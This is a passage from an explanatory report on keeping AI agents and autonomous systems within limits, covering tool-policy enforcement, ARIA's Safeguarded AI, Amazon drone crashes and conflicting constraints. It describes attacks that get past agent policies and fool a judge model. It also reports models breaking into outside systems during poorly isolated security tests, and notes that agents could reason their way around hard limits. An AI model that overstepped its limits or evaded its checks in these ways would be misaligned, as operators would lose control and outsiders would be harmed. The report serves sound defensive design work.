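AgentSpec's perfect score is less surprising because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards they were testing. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model missed about 29% of the hazards. In a separate test on risky computer code, the handwritten rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them, about one in six, harmless on inspection. In real use, those false alarms would have interrupted someone unnecessarily.

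On the long tasks, Sapien's detailed policies blocked more attacks and allowed more useful work than a list of allowed tools. Such a list can only allow a tool for every purpose or block it completely, so the model that wrote the lists often left out sensitive tools. When a to-do list required an email reply, the tool list blocked all email and the task failed, while Sapien allowed email only to the person who had sent the to-do list.

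Detailed policies can also fail in more ways. One Sapien policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Writing the policies takes time. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without limits, although each check by ordinary code took less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time.

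Limits that depend on meaning, such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully, are also hard to check with code. More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out involved such questions. Sapien can use another language model to judge them, but Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

Other designs control how information moves between calls. Shi and colleagues describe CaMeL, which fixes the program's steps from the user's request so that untrusted data cannot change them. They note that it requires changing the agent's architecture and affects how many tasks the agent can complete. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE matched the security of information-flow control on AgentDojo and completed substantially more tasks.

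Yes-or-no rules work poorly when the facts are uncertain, for example when a classifier is 80% sure that a file is confidential. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a method that calculates a bound on the probability of a violation and blocks the action if the bound is too high, much like a chance constraint. In its tests on command-line agents, deterministic rules often made the agents less secure, less useful or both.

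### Why teams relax their limits

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations, and surveyed 80 others. Some teams knew the risks but were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance. One interviewee said that for the sake of efficiency, "we run with our eyes closed" and deal with problems when they occur.

Some limits also become unnecessary as models improve. Interviewees described rules that had compensated for a weak model but held back its stronger successor. Removing these rules makes sense, but a team may find it hard to tell them apart from limits that protect users however capable the model is, such as a spending cap.

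*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which describes how to turn written instructions into enforceable rules, reports from field testing that overly narrow policies lead developers to disable protections. A slightly wider policy that stays switched on may therefore prevent more harm than a strict one.

In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls, restricting permissions and requiring human authorisation. These ratings reflect what builders believe works and do not measure harm prevented. Large technology companies employed 15 of the 20 interviewees, so smaller teams may face different pressures.

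### Safeguarded AI: proving that an agent stays within bounds

A tool policy restricts what an agent does, but the operator usually cares about the consequences. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to prove limits on consequences. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. It needs:

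- a world model, which describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves;
- a specification, which states the acceptable outcomes, such as a maximum probability of harm;
- a proof certificate, which shows that the AI system meets the specification in that world model.

Dalrymple's proposed uses included steering radio beams and allocating frequencies in 5G networks. For the antenna assistant, the world model would describe how tilt, traffic and buildings affect users' signals. The specification might require that, with a probability of 99.9%, at least 95% of users have an adequate signal. AI systems would help build the model, train the controller and search for a proof, and a much simpler program would check the proof. The proof certificate could be a barrier function, which is often hard to find but easier to check.

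The case for this approach is that a proof can cover every starting condition in an infinite set, as long as the world model is accurate, while tests cover only the situations someone tries. An antenna controller might pass 10,000 simulated days and fail on the next one. Dalrymple also hoped that profitable demonstrations would persuade developers to use powerful AI only inside such systems.

In April 2025, ARIA funded nine UK teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The programme changed course that November, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning and put the money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster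 than expected and would probably soon provide many of the capabilities the plan was meant to develop.

ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems, but let existing projects finish. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann made cybersecurity the initial focus and considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. It still lists electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible uses, but no longer lists telecommunications.

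The main objection is that nobody can write a complete specification of safety in the real world. A proof about total coverage would not guarantee coverage at a particular hospital, and it could hold for a world model that omits a new building. Simpler tool policies have the same problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that its own rules do not prove a policy is complete.

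Dalrymple's answer was to build tools that help experts and AI systems develop specifications together and improve them over time. Ammann acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. She proposes tools that look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and monitors that check whether the world still matches the model.

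An incomplete specification can still be useful, because a valid proof rules out the harms the specification names, and people can read and criticise a specification more easily than they can a neural network. This approach seems most promising for systems like the antenna controller, where engineers can list and measure the main harms. It is much harder to apply to a general assistant, whose next request could involve a kind of harm nobody thought to include.

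## When the envelope is wrong or leaves no plan

An agent can obey every limit in its envelope and still crash. The model behind the envelope may omit a hazard, a sensor may give the wrong height or position, or conditions may change after the agent has made its plan. In each case, the planner finds a plan and reports that it is safe. Conflicting limits cause a more visible failure because the planner has no plan to return.

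Crashes of Amazon's delivery drones illustrate two problems, a hazard missing from the envelope and a wrong measurement. The drone, the MK30, weighs about 38 kg, takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane and drops its parcel from about 4 m.

### A crane that was missing from the map

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, described the sequence in factual records republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The times for the second drone come from a separate record on that site.

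| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area and find no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves, with a planned height of about 200 feet (61 m) |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The crews normally scanned twice a day, so the next scan was due around midday. By the first crash, the crane had been standing for almost two hours.

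This sequence of events does not show who or what was at fault. Amazon resumed flights two days after the crashes (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Its internal review found no fault in its systems, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions (Particle.news, *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents pilots of crewed aircraft, argued that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a systemic problem. Both could be right if the drones worked as designed but the design relied too heavily on a map that crews updated twice a day.

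More frequent scans would help. If a crane goes up at a random time between scans five hours apart, it stands unrecorded for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would cut that to half an hour, but the crews would have to do five times as many. The drones could also fly higher. This crane could reach 300.6 feet, so a drone at 350 feet would have cleared it. The extra climb would use more energy, and the drone would need a wider ground buffer because it could fall further from its route.

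Cables are harder to spot than cranes. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) describes a crash in a Detroit suburb on 20 November 2026. According to a preliminary FAA notice, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage during take-off, then became entangled in power lines. The customer said the cable had knocked off a propeller. As of 25 November, the FAA was still investigating and the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate. The customer also said his home was now on a no-drone list, which prevents a repeat at that address but leaves the risk from cables at other homes.

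Software agents can have a similar gap in their envelope. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, described security tests in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had thought the tests were isolated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

### Motors that stopped in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, two MK30s were returning from test deliveries at Amazon's range in Pendleton, Oregon. One switched off its motors 217 feet (66 m) above the ground. Four minutes later, the other did the same at 183 feet. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of power.

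The role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg reviewed NTSB documents and reported that the update had made the drones' lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, more prone to errors in rain. Its report, carried by Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), describes light rain during the flights. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

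Three unnamed people also told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor that might have prevented the crashes. The previous model had two metal switches that pressed in when it touched the ground, and one of the three people said that model's software confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. It said it now used several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident.

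A two-out-of-three vote would falsely report a landing only about three times in a million flights if each sensor did so once in 1,000 flights and the errors were independent. But the two drones in Oregon failed within minutes of each other after the same update. Three identical lidars running the same software would probably have failed together too, so the sensors should work in different ways. Each extra sensor adds weight and maintenance, and may introduce new faults. If mud jammed both switches, for example, the propellers might keep spinning after the drone had landed.

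Switching off the motors is safe on the ground, so the rule was reasonable. A safety filter using the same altitude reading would also have allowed the shutdown. A simpler protection is to compare each reading with the ones before it. A drone that was 66 m up a second ago and descends at 5 m/s cannot have landed, because the descent takes about 13 seconds. This check catches a sudden error but could miss one that grows gradually.

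The problem has also occurred outside Amazon and with sensors other than lidar. In 2019, an experimental aircraft built by Aurora Flight Sciences crashed while landing in Virginia. The NTSB found that excessive vibration had triggered its ground-sensing system, and the autopilot slowed the rotors while the aircraft was still in the air.

Fixing sensors can also interrupt the service. According to FLYING, Amazon stopped commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 because dust in Arizona could disturb the altitude readings, and restarted them in April.

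### When new information arrives after take-off

A plan can start out correct and become unsafe because the wind strengthens or a temporary no-fly zone takes effect. The usual remedy is to keep checking the rest of the plan against fresh data during the flight. The operator can also give each piece of information an expiry time, such as 30 minutes for a wind reading, and forbid flights that depend on expired data. This rule also blocks some flights that would have been safe, especially when a weather station or data link fails.

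An accident is new information too. In Tolleson, the second drone took off about seven minutes after the first hit the crane. A rule that held later flights whenever a drone unexpectedly stopped reporting its position could have kept the second drone on the ground. But false alarms would disrupt a large service. Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Gil. If one flight in 1,000 lost contact for a harmless reason, the rule would stop traffic somewhere about six times a day.

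### How a search selects favourable errors

A feasible plan picked at random usually has some room to spare, but the best one often runs up to a limit because better-scoring plans lie beyond it. A small error can then make the chosen plan unsafe.

Searching many plans makes this worse. Suppose a planner considers 20 shortcuts, each of which would use very slightly more energy than the battery holds. A check estimates the energy for each one and rejects it unless the estimate leaves a margin of two standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the check wrongly passes an unsafe shortcut 2.3% of the time. With independent errors, the probability that at least one of the 20 passes is

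1 − 0.977²⁰ = 37%

If the shortcuts score better than the safe routes, the planner will choose a shortcut whenever one passes the check. A check that is wrong 2.3% of the time therefore leads to an unsafe flight 37% of the time.

| Unsafe plans considered | Chance that at least one passes | Margin that would keep this chance at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 20 | 37% | 3.0 |
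| 100 | 90% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 4.1 |

The larger margins reduce the service area. For the battery in the section on uncertainty, raising the margin from 2 to 3.5 standard deviations would shrink the area from 69% of its full size to 55%.

Independent errors are close to the worst case here. If one cold battery distorts all 20 estimates equally, they are all right or all wrong, and the risk stays at 2.3%. Most real searches probably fall between these two cases.

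The same selection makes scores look too good. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose several routes are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 units on average, and the highest of 20 by 1.87.

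A better solver does not fix this. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a simple bound. If every estimate is within ε of the true expected value, and the search finds a plan whose estimate is within δ of the highest one, then

value lost ≤ 2ε + δ

The factor of two arises because the planner may underestimate the best plan by up to ε and overestimate the chosen one by up to ε. If ε is 1 unit and δ is 0.5, the loss is at most 2.5 units, and a perfect search lowers that limit only to 2. According to the paper, ε must cover the error on every plan the search could choose, including kinds nobody has tried. The average error on past plans does not provide such a bound.

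A second check can help if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the shortcut example, adding a second check with the same 2.3% error rate would reduce the chance that any unsafe shortcut gets through from 37% to about 1%. It would also reject more safe routes. A route with three standard deviations of room would pass one check 84% of the time, but both only 71%.

The second check should use data that the search did not use. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that a decision tends to look better on the data used to choose it than it turns out to be, much as a machine-learning model can overfit its training data. If engineers keep adjusting the planner until its plans pass the second check, that check becomes part of the search and loses much of its value.

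### A drone with no legal place to land

Suppose a headwind has left a delivery drone with 12% of its charge. Flying to the depot would use 15 percentage points. Flying to the only landing site within reach would use 6, but that site is 200 m inside a restricted zone. The operator requires the drone to stay out of the zone and land with at least 5% charge, so no plan satisfies both limits. An error message from the solver is of little use, because the drone will soon come down with or without a plan.

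Ideally, the planner would have kept the drone in its recoverable set, where it can always reach a legal landing site. But the headwind may have been stronger than the planner's margin allowed, or the authorities may have closed the zone after take-off.

**Slack variables.** A slack variable is an amount by which a plan may exceed a limit. The planner replaces gᵢ(plan) ≤ 0 with

gᵢ(plan) ≤ sᵢ, where sᵢ ≥ 0

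and minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. With enough slack, a plan always exists. The weights then decide which limit the drone breaks:

| Plan | Charge below the 5% reserve | Distance inside the zone | Cost at 10 per point and 1 per metre | Cost at 30 per point and 1 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly toward the depot | 8 points | 0 m | 80 | 240 |
| Land in the zone | 0 points | 200 m | 200 | 200 |

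With the lower weight on charge, the planner sends the drone toward the depot, and it runs out of power and crashes on the way. The weighted sum treats each missing point of charge as equally bad, although landing with 4% instead of 5% hardly matters and running out in the air could kill someone. Slack also makes every limit soft, so the planner should allow slack only after confirming that no plan meets the original limits. Otherwise, a drone with a full battery might cross the zone to save time.

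A strict priority order needs no weights. The operator might rank the limits like this:

1. Do not run out of charge in the air.
2. Stay out of restricted zones.
3. Land with at least 5% of the charge.
4. Arrive on time.

The planner keeps only the plans that come closest to meeting the highest-priority limit, then repeats this with the remaining plans for each lower-priority limit. In the drone example, it discards the flight to the depot, then picks the landing route that covers the least distance inside the zone.

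The drawback is that a tiny improvement at the top of the list outweighs any loss further down. If one route has a 0.010% chance of running out of charge and another has 0.011%, the planner chooses the first, even if it crosses an extra kilometre of restricted airspace. The operator can treat such small differences as ties, but then has to decide what counts as small. The planner may also need to solve a separate problem for each level, which takes time that a drone in trouble may not have.

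The operator can avoid most of that computation by choosing a fallback before take-off: an emergency landing site for each stretch of the route, where the drone goes if the planner fails. Someone has to inspect these sites and keep them clear, and stretches without one become off-limits. The operator could also ask the authorities in advance for permission to make emergency landings in the zone, which would prevent the conflict.

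**Handing over to a person.** A person may have information the drone lacks, for example that the zone is empty today, and can call whoever controls the zone. But waiting uses energy. If hovering takes 2 points of charge a minute, the example drone starts to use its reserve after 30 seconds, and after three minutes it can no longer reach the landing site. A request for help therefore needs a deadline and a default action, such as landing in the zone if nobody answers within 30 seconds. One supervisor may be enough for 20 drones on a normal day, but a sudden storm could make ten of them request help at once.

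### Conflicts that a ranking cannot settle

Designers can rank the limits they expect to conflict, but they will not anticipate every conflict. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (AAAI, 2026), Jones, Wray and Laird examine what an agent would need to know to handle an unforeseen one.

They divide conflicts by cause. Some rules contradict each other or rest on values that can't be compared on a common scale, and designers can often find these conflicts before deployment. Other rules are consistent with each other, but a situation arises in which no available action satisfies them all, as with the low-battery drone. Uncertainty about the situation or an action's effects can create a conflict or make it worse.

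The proposed process has five steps. The agent recognises that the conflict is new, identifies its type, looks for relevant information, compares possible courses of action, and carries one out while monitoring whether it resolves the conflict.

In one simulation, an autonomous ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it learns that a sailor fell overboard somewhere 5 to 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back 10 miles and still reach port. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 versions with different fuel margins and different weights for the rescue and the return. Weighing the two goals looked reasonable on average, but it sometimes made the ship head for port after it had spotted the sailor, which most people would find unacceptable. Another rule did nearly as well overall. It let the ship abandon the search when fuel ran low, but required it to complete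 the rescue once it had found the sailor. A fixed ranking of "rescue" and "return" cannot express this rule, because the priority of the rescue depends on whether the ship has found the sailor.

In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the autonomous ship can reach only one in time. All four attacks trigger the same duty, so ranking duties does not help. The same would happen if two delivery drones with low batteries needed the only free landing pad. The researchers compared three ways to decide, by choosing the nearest attack, the ship with the highest likely ransom, or the ship where intervening would avoid the most ransom on average. The last did best over 1,000 runs, which is not surprising because they measured success by the ransom avoided.

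In a variation, two of the merchant ships have water cannons, and the agent's command has sent it a memo about the cannons. An agent that ignored the memo did worse because it sometimes protected ships that could defend themselves. Jones and colleagues add that the agent also has to judge the source of its information, since a command memo deserves more trust than a random social media post.

Sometimes a new action removes the conflict. In one scenario, for which there are no simulation results, the ship must stop a pirate attack but also inspect an unidentified object adrift in the shipping lane. It sends a small drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates, and then inspects the object.

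The study identifies useful kinds of information, but in the simulations the agent already has it. The researchers did not test whether an agent could find it quickly enough, or ask people which choices they would prefer. They acknowledge that searching thoroughly conflicts with responding quickly. An agent allowed to reinterpret its duties could also reason its way around a limit that should have stayed hard, so an operator would probably want to allow this only when no plan meets every limit.

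### When stopping is not safe

In many fallbacks, the agent stops, which can create a new danger. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Zoox's automated vehicles because they braked suddenly and other vehicles hit them from behind (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Braking keeps a vehicle farther from an obstacle ahead but reduces its distance from the car behind.

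Amazon's drones have a fallback called a safe contingent landing. When an MK30 drone meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or other air traffic, it switches to vertical flight and scans for a clear place to land. FLYING reports that an MK30 landed this way after clipping an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, with only minor damage to its propellers.

In a February 2025 test, Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 as it hovered there, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The MK30 detected the drone and descended, but hit the cart on the way down. After coming to rest, it took off again without being told to, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

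Nobody was hurt in the test, but the fallback moved the drone away from one hazard and into another, and the drone did not stay on the ground afterward. A fallback needs its own checks. Before descending, a drone should confirm that the space below is clear, and after landing it should keep its motors off until a person or an independent check allows a restart. These checks take time and can fail too, so the operator has to decide what the drone should do if no landing spot passes.

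Agents that do not move can have the same problem. Suppose a mast fails, and a network agent raises the tilt of a neighbouring antenna to reach the users who lost service. If the agent then stops working and its fallback restores yesterday's tilt, those users lose their signal again. A software agent that halts while moving customer records might have deleted the originals without saving the copies. Designers can prevent this by having the agent save and verify each copy before it deletes anything, though this requires extra storage and slows the transfer.
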